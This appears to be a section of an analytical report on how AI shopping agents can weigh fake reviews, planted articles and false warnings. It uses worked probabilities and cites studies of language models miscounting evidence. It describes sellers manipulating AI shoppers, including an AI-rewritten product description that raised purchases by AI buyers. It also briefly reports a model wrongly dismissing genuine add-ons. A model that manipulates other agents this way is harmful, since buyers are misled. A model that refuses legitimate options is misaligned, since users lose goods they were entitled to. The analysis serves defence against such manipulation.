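An agent can group articles by source to find out how many separate reports it has, but any of those reports may still be forged. The agent can allow for this by giving each one a smaller likelihood ratio, which in some cases makes praise a reason for doubt.

### Praise when some of it is forged

Suppose an honest reviewer praises a good product with probability p and a bad one with probability q. Forgers write a share f1 of the reports on good products and a share f0 of those on bad ones, and they always praise. A report on a good product is favourable if a forger wrote it, which has probability f1, or if an honest reviewer wrote it and liked the product, which has probability (1 − f1)p. The same reasoning for bad products gives

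likelihood ratio of praise = (f1 + (1 − f1)p) / (f0 + (1 − f0)q)

Complaints come only from honest reviewers here, so

likelihood ratio of a complaint = (1 − f1)(1 − p) / ((1 − f0)(1 − q))

The table assumes that p is 0.8 and q is 0.3.

| Who forges | f1 | f0 | Ratio for praise | Ratio for a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 2.67 | 0.29 |
| Sellers of good and bad products alike | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.38 | 0.29 |
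| Only sellers of bad products | 0 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 2.86 |

If only bad products have forged reviews, a favourable review stops being evidence that a product is good once forgers write 71% of the bad products' reviews. Amazon may be close to this point. Gandhi and colleagues' estimates imply that 69% of reviews are favourable for products that buy reviews, compared with 64% for the better products that don't. The likelihood ratio for a favourable review is therefore 0.64/0.69, or 0.93, which makes it slight evidence that the product buys reviews.

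Complaints keep their full weight when good and bad products have equal shares of forged reviews. In the last row, a complaint counts in the product's favour, because complaints make up 20% of a good product's reviews but only 7% of a bad one's, which include a larger share of fakes. This applies only to an agent that knows only that a review is negative. If the review describes a sole that came off in a week, that detail is still evidence against the product. Rivals can also forge complaints, although a badged complaint costs them more than praise costs the seller.

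An agent shouldn't multiply these ratios across reviews. At 1.38 each, ten favourable reviews would multiply the odds by 26, but one seller may have bought all ten and can buy more whenever the rating slips. Treating the whole rating as one report is safer, and f0 is then the share of bad products whose sellers have bought their rating.

### One purchase from start to finish

An agent is looking for waterproof shoes and finds an $80 pair with 4.6 stars from 200 badged reviews. Three articles rank the pair first. The table shows the numbers the agent uses and where each comes from.

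| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of this type that keep water out | 20% | Assumed |
| Chance of honest praise for a good pair and a bad pair | 80% and 30% | Assumed |
| Good pairs with a bought rating | 0% | Estimated from costs |
| Bad pairs with a bought rating | 50% | Assumed |
| Likelihood ratio of the rating | 1.23 | Calculated |
| Planted articles, for good and bad pairs alike | 50% | Assumed |
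| Likelihood ratio of the three articles together | 1.38 | Calculated |
| Chance that this pair keeps water out | 30% | Calculated |
| User's gain from a good pair and loss from a leaky one | $40 and $30 | Assumed |

The agent starts by estimating the forged share. The seller could have reached 4.6 stars by buying 100 of the badged reviews. By the earlier estimates for $80 shoes, that would be profitable for the maker of a cheap pair but not for the maker of a better one, so the agent expects only bad pairs to have bought ratings. Some sellers of bad pairs are honest or afraid of losing their accounts, and the agent can't tell from costs how many cheat, so the 50% is a guess. A platform could improve on it. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) found that the pattern of reviewers shared between Amazon products strongly predicted which products' sellers buy fake reviews.

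Next, the agent counts the three articles as one report, because the second and third contain no names or figures that are missing from the first. Planting an article costs almost nothing, so sellers of good shoes may do it too, which is why the forged share is the same for good and bad shoes.

Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 4 by 1.23 and 1.38 gives odds of about 0.43 to 1, a probability of 30%. This assumes that the articles' writers didn't rely on the rating. An agent that ignored forgery and counted every article separately would have multiplied the odds by 2.67 four times and reached 93%.

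Buying makes sense when

chance the pair is good × gain > chance it is bad × loss

which here requires a chance above 43%. At 30% the agent shouldn't buy on this evidence. The answer doesn't depend on the exact guess about bad sellers, because the chance would pass 43% only if fewer than about 10% of them bought their ratings.

The agent can also check further. Suppose the user could order the pair, stand it in a tray of water for an hour and send it back if it leaks, at a cost of $5 in postage and trouble. A perfect check is worth at most

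- chance the pair is good × gain, if the agent would otherwise not buy
- chance the pair is bad × loss, if it would otherwise buy

The tray test is therefore worth up to 0.30 × $40, or $12, and the agent should recommend it. If the test were right only 90% of the time, it would still be worth about $8.70. If no check cost less than it was worth, the agent should abstain and tell the user why.

The overconfident agent would have skipped the test because, at 93%, a check seems to be worth only about $2. An agent that overcounts its evidence therefore also sees less reason to look for more.

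A check is worth more when more is at stake. If a software package has a 2% chance of stealing $5,000, an agent that would otherwise install it should be willing to spend up to $100 to make sure it is safe. An agent choosing a $10 phone case can usually skip the check.

### The trouble with counting each source once

Merging the three articles was right because the second and third were copies. When reports from one source aren't copies, merging them discards evidence, and Shao and colleagues measured how much in 2,976 test cases. Each case was a yes-or-no question with three reports from each of two sources. Any single report was right 65% of the time. The prompt gave this figure and the correlation between reports from the same source, so a program could calculate the exact probability that the answer was yes.

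The researchers first compared rules without using a language model. The table shows each rule's average squared distance from the exact probability.

| Correlation within a source | Exact worth of three agreeing reports | Count every report | Keep each source's earliest report | One majority vote per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
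| 0.6 | 1.274 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

An error of 0.0447 means the rule's probability is typically off by about 21 percentage points. Taking a majority vote within each source looks like the best default for an agent that doesn't know the correlation, because it does badly only when the reports are fully independent. Keeping the earliest report also has the weakness that whoever posts first decides the source's whole vote.

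Shao and colleagues then told four models to use only the earliest report from each source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in every case. Their answers had been almost exactly right without it, but when the reports were independent, following it raised their error to 0.044, which increased their total prediction error by about a third.

Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to overcount, so the instruction helped it by 0.030 when reports were copies and hurt it by about as much when they were independent. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction exactly in only 165 of the 744 cases with independent reports, but it still improved by 0.014 in those cases because it had been giving the reports too little weight and the instruction led it to give them more.

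A gentler note said that a copy adds nothing, that different original reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. This note did almost no harm to any of the four, but it helped Haiku much less than the strict rule did when the reports were copies.

These models had information that a shopping agent never gets. With the correlation given in numbers, Opus and Sol both matched the exact answer in all 998 cases. In a follow-up, the researchers described the correlation in words instead, and Opus matched the exact answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435. A developer should therefore test any such instruction on the model that will use it. Shao and colleagues' full set of tests cost between $0.43 and $80 per model.

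### Getting a model to apply the discount

An agent that counts evidence by source must also group records by source correctly. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, four small open models read the same 160 words in favour of one answer, laid out as either one record or four. Splitting one source's words into four records raised the probability of that answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four sources' words into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points, so merging too readily can distort the weight of evidence about as much as splitting too readily. Some of this came from the extra headings, as the effects were between 0.6 and 13 points with identical layouts. In a further test with invented products, two of the eight effects reversed.

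If papers are grouped correctly, an instruction can be enough to stop an agent from counting the same evidence twice. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* reports that, in each of two medical examples, GPT-5.5 treated two papers on one clinical trial as separate confirmation in four runs in five. When told to combine papers by trial, it made this error in no runs and still gave credit to a second, independent trial. This is encouraging, but two examples are very few.

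Training can also reduce the effect of repeated evidence. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models on invented reports, each labelled with the earlier report it came from. After ordinary training, relaying one observation eight times shifted the models' answers about as much as a move from 50% to 74%. When training also penalised any shift caused by a relay, the effect fell by 89% to 91%, to about the size of a move from 50% to 52% or 53%. The models' errors in responding to new observations also fell, by 41% and 44%, so they hadn't just learned to ignore everything. But the method assumes that the labels are correct, and a forger would lie about a report's origin.

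Labelling evidence as unreliable is a weaker remedy. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave small open models two conflicting sources and marked one as corrupted or incomplete. The models followed the more recent source more consistently than the reliable one. Larger models vary widely in how much a source's reliability affects their choices. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B nearly always recognised which of two sources had the better track record, but swapping the records had no net effect on its choices, while the same swap reversed every choice GPT-6 Sol made.

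A developer can avoid depending on this by having an ordinary program do the arithmetic. The model would read the pages and suggest which reports share a source, and the program would apply the ratios.

### Too much distrust

An agent that gives no weight to evidence that is easy to fake also makes mistakes, and users seldom notice them because they never see the shops and warnings the agent ignored.

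Requiring many reviews hurts new sellers most. If agents buy only from shops with at least 50 reviews, a new shop with five honest ones never gets the customers who would write the other 45. Ratings then reflect where agents sent buyers as well as what buyers thought. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) notes that a platform can distort overall ratings by steering attention towards some items, even when every individual rating is unbiased. An agent could try new sellers with small, returnable orders, where a mistake costs little.

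Ignoring everyone without a proof of personhood would be a similar mistake, because few honest people currently have one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the same kind of mistake when it dismissed real OpenClaw add-ons.

Ignoring a true warning can be the most expensive mistake. Suppose one package in 1,000 steals $5,000, and an honest package is worth $20 to the user. The expected loss is $5, so the agent would install it. Now suppose an anonymous account with no history says that the package stole its passwords. If such a post is five times as likely for a malicious package as for a safe one, the chance of theft rises to only about 0.5%. The accusation is still probably false, but the expected loss is now about $25, more than the package is worth. The agent should check the code or choose something else.

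An agent that acts on easily faked warnings is vulnerable to false alarms, since a developer could post warnings about every competing software package. The agent can limit the damage by responding to such a warning with a quick check, such as scanning the package's code, and by recognizing that 50 similar warnings from new accounts may all come from one person.

### When many agents rely on the same signal

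A signal can also lose value because agents trust it. The forger's gain is roughly

number of agents that read the fake × chance it changes a purchase × profit per sale

Suppose a planted article costs $100, changes one purchase in 100 and earns $50 per sale. It pays for itself after 200 agents have read it. Nobody would bother to fake such articles if only a handful of careful shoppers relied on them, but faking them becomes worthwhile when an assistant with a million users does.

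The attack is also easier to perfect when agents are similar. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) points out that the same input reliably produces the same biased choice across millions of interactions. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), an AI seller rewrote a product's description once, using data on competitors' sales. The new description significantly raised the product's share of purchases by AI shoppers in a quarter of the experiments.

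Filters are a particular problem because they reward sellers for reaching a cutoff. *Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026) models sellers who can pay to raise their ratings and earn a bonus for showing the top score. An agent that considers only five-star products creates such a bonus. In the table's invented example, half of all sellers are good, and a large bonus leads 90% of those below the top score to pay for a higher rating.

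| Rating shown | Share of sellers before the bonus | Good sellers among them | Share of sellers after the bonus | Good sellers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 40% | 25% | 4% | 25% |
| 4.9 | 40% | 60% | 4% | 60% |
| 5.0 | 20% | 80% | 92% | 51% |

A seller with 4.9 stars is now a better choice than one with 5.0. An agent that knows this will interpret each rating correctly but still learn very little, because nearly every seller has five stars. In this example, the bonus destroys 94% of the ratings' value to buyers, by Nguyen's measure. Discounting the ratings keeps the agent from being fooled, but it can't recover the differences between sellers that the fake ratings have hidden.

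Nguyen assumes that good and bad sellers with the same honest rating are equally likely to cheat. If bad sellers cheat more, as the Amazon evidence suggests, the top rating would be even less trustworthy. Nguyen also shows that a reversal between neighbouring ratings can occur only where the higher one earns an extra reward. Agents could therefore help by letting their interest rise gradually with a rating instead of using a cutoff.

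They could also rely on the rating less. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a decision-maker who estimates quality by multiplying a score by a weight w. The more weight the score gets, the more people inflate it. In a simple case where honest scores and the ability to game them vary equally and are unrelated, the average squared error is

(1 − w)² + w⁴

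The first term is the error from underusing the honest part of the score, and the second is the error from gaming. A weight of 1, which would be ideal if nobody cheated, gives an error of 1, the same as ignoring the score. A decision-maker who kept re-estimating the weight from new data would settle at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

Keeping the weight at 0.59 takes discipline, because people game the score less at that weight, which makes the data seem to justify 0.74. It also makes sense only for someone whose choices affect how people behave. One shopper's agent can't influence sellers, so it should use whatever weight the current data support. A company whose model makes millions of purchases can influence them, though it may lose users to a rival that takes full advantage of the cleaner data.

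### Secret rules, audits and shared tests

Companies could keep their agents' rules secret so that forgers don't know what to fake, but secrecy can also make the agents less accurate. A designer who publishes a rule can predict how people will respond and allow for it, which is harder when people have to guess the rule. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the difference in error between a hidden and a published rule the "price of opacity" and give a condition under which secrecy always does worse. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) similarly finds that hiding the current rule can weaken the guaranteed limit on mistakes when people respond to a mixture of past rules. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), the price of opacity can be positive or negative, so secrecy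 can increase or reduce error. An agent's rules are also hard to hide from a seller who can run the same model.

Varying the checks is more promising. Suppose there are ten kinds of evidence about a shoe, such as repair forums, return rates and old one-star reviews, and each agent picks three at random. If a forger fakes five kinds, all three of an agent's picks will be fake only 8% of the time. The forger has to fake nine kinds to raise that to 70%. This helps only if each kind takes separate effort to fake and the agent becomes suspicious when its picks disagree. Model updates already provide some accidental variety. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* reports that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the model's preferred position on the page from the bottom row to the top.

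Random audits also punish forgers. A shopping service could buy and test a random sample of products and stop recommending sellers whose goods don't match their ratings. By the earlier estimates, the maker of the cheap shoes gains $23,400 from fake reviews after paying for them. If losing the service's customers would cost the maker $100,000, the service has to catch more than 23% of such sellers to deter them. It would have to catch a larger share if sellers could return under new names, because they would lose much less when caught.

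*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) finds that the best audit policy is simple when everyone above a threshold qualifies, but a good policy is hard to find when places are limited. Shopping is usually the harder case, because every seller is competing to supply the one pair of shoes the user wants.

Direct tests avoid much of the problem because they don't depend on what anyone says about the product. They also suit AI models better than conflicting reports do. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study differed widely in how they weighed such reports, but several reached 97% to 100% accuracy once a trusted record settled the question. The tester should buy the product anonymously so that the seller can't supply a specially made one.

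Users can split the price of a test that is too expensive for one of them. If 10,000 users share a $200 laboratory test, each pays 2 cents for information that was worth up to $12 in the shoe example. But a verdict that 10,000 agents follow is worth far more than $200 to a dishonest seller, so as the lab's audience grows, the lab needs a larger stake or more frequent repeat tests by others.
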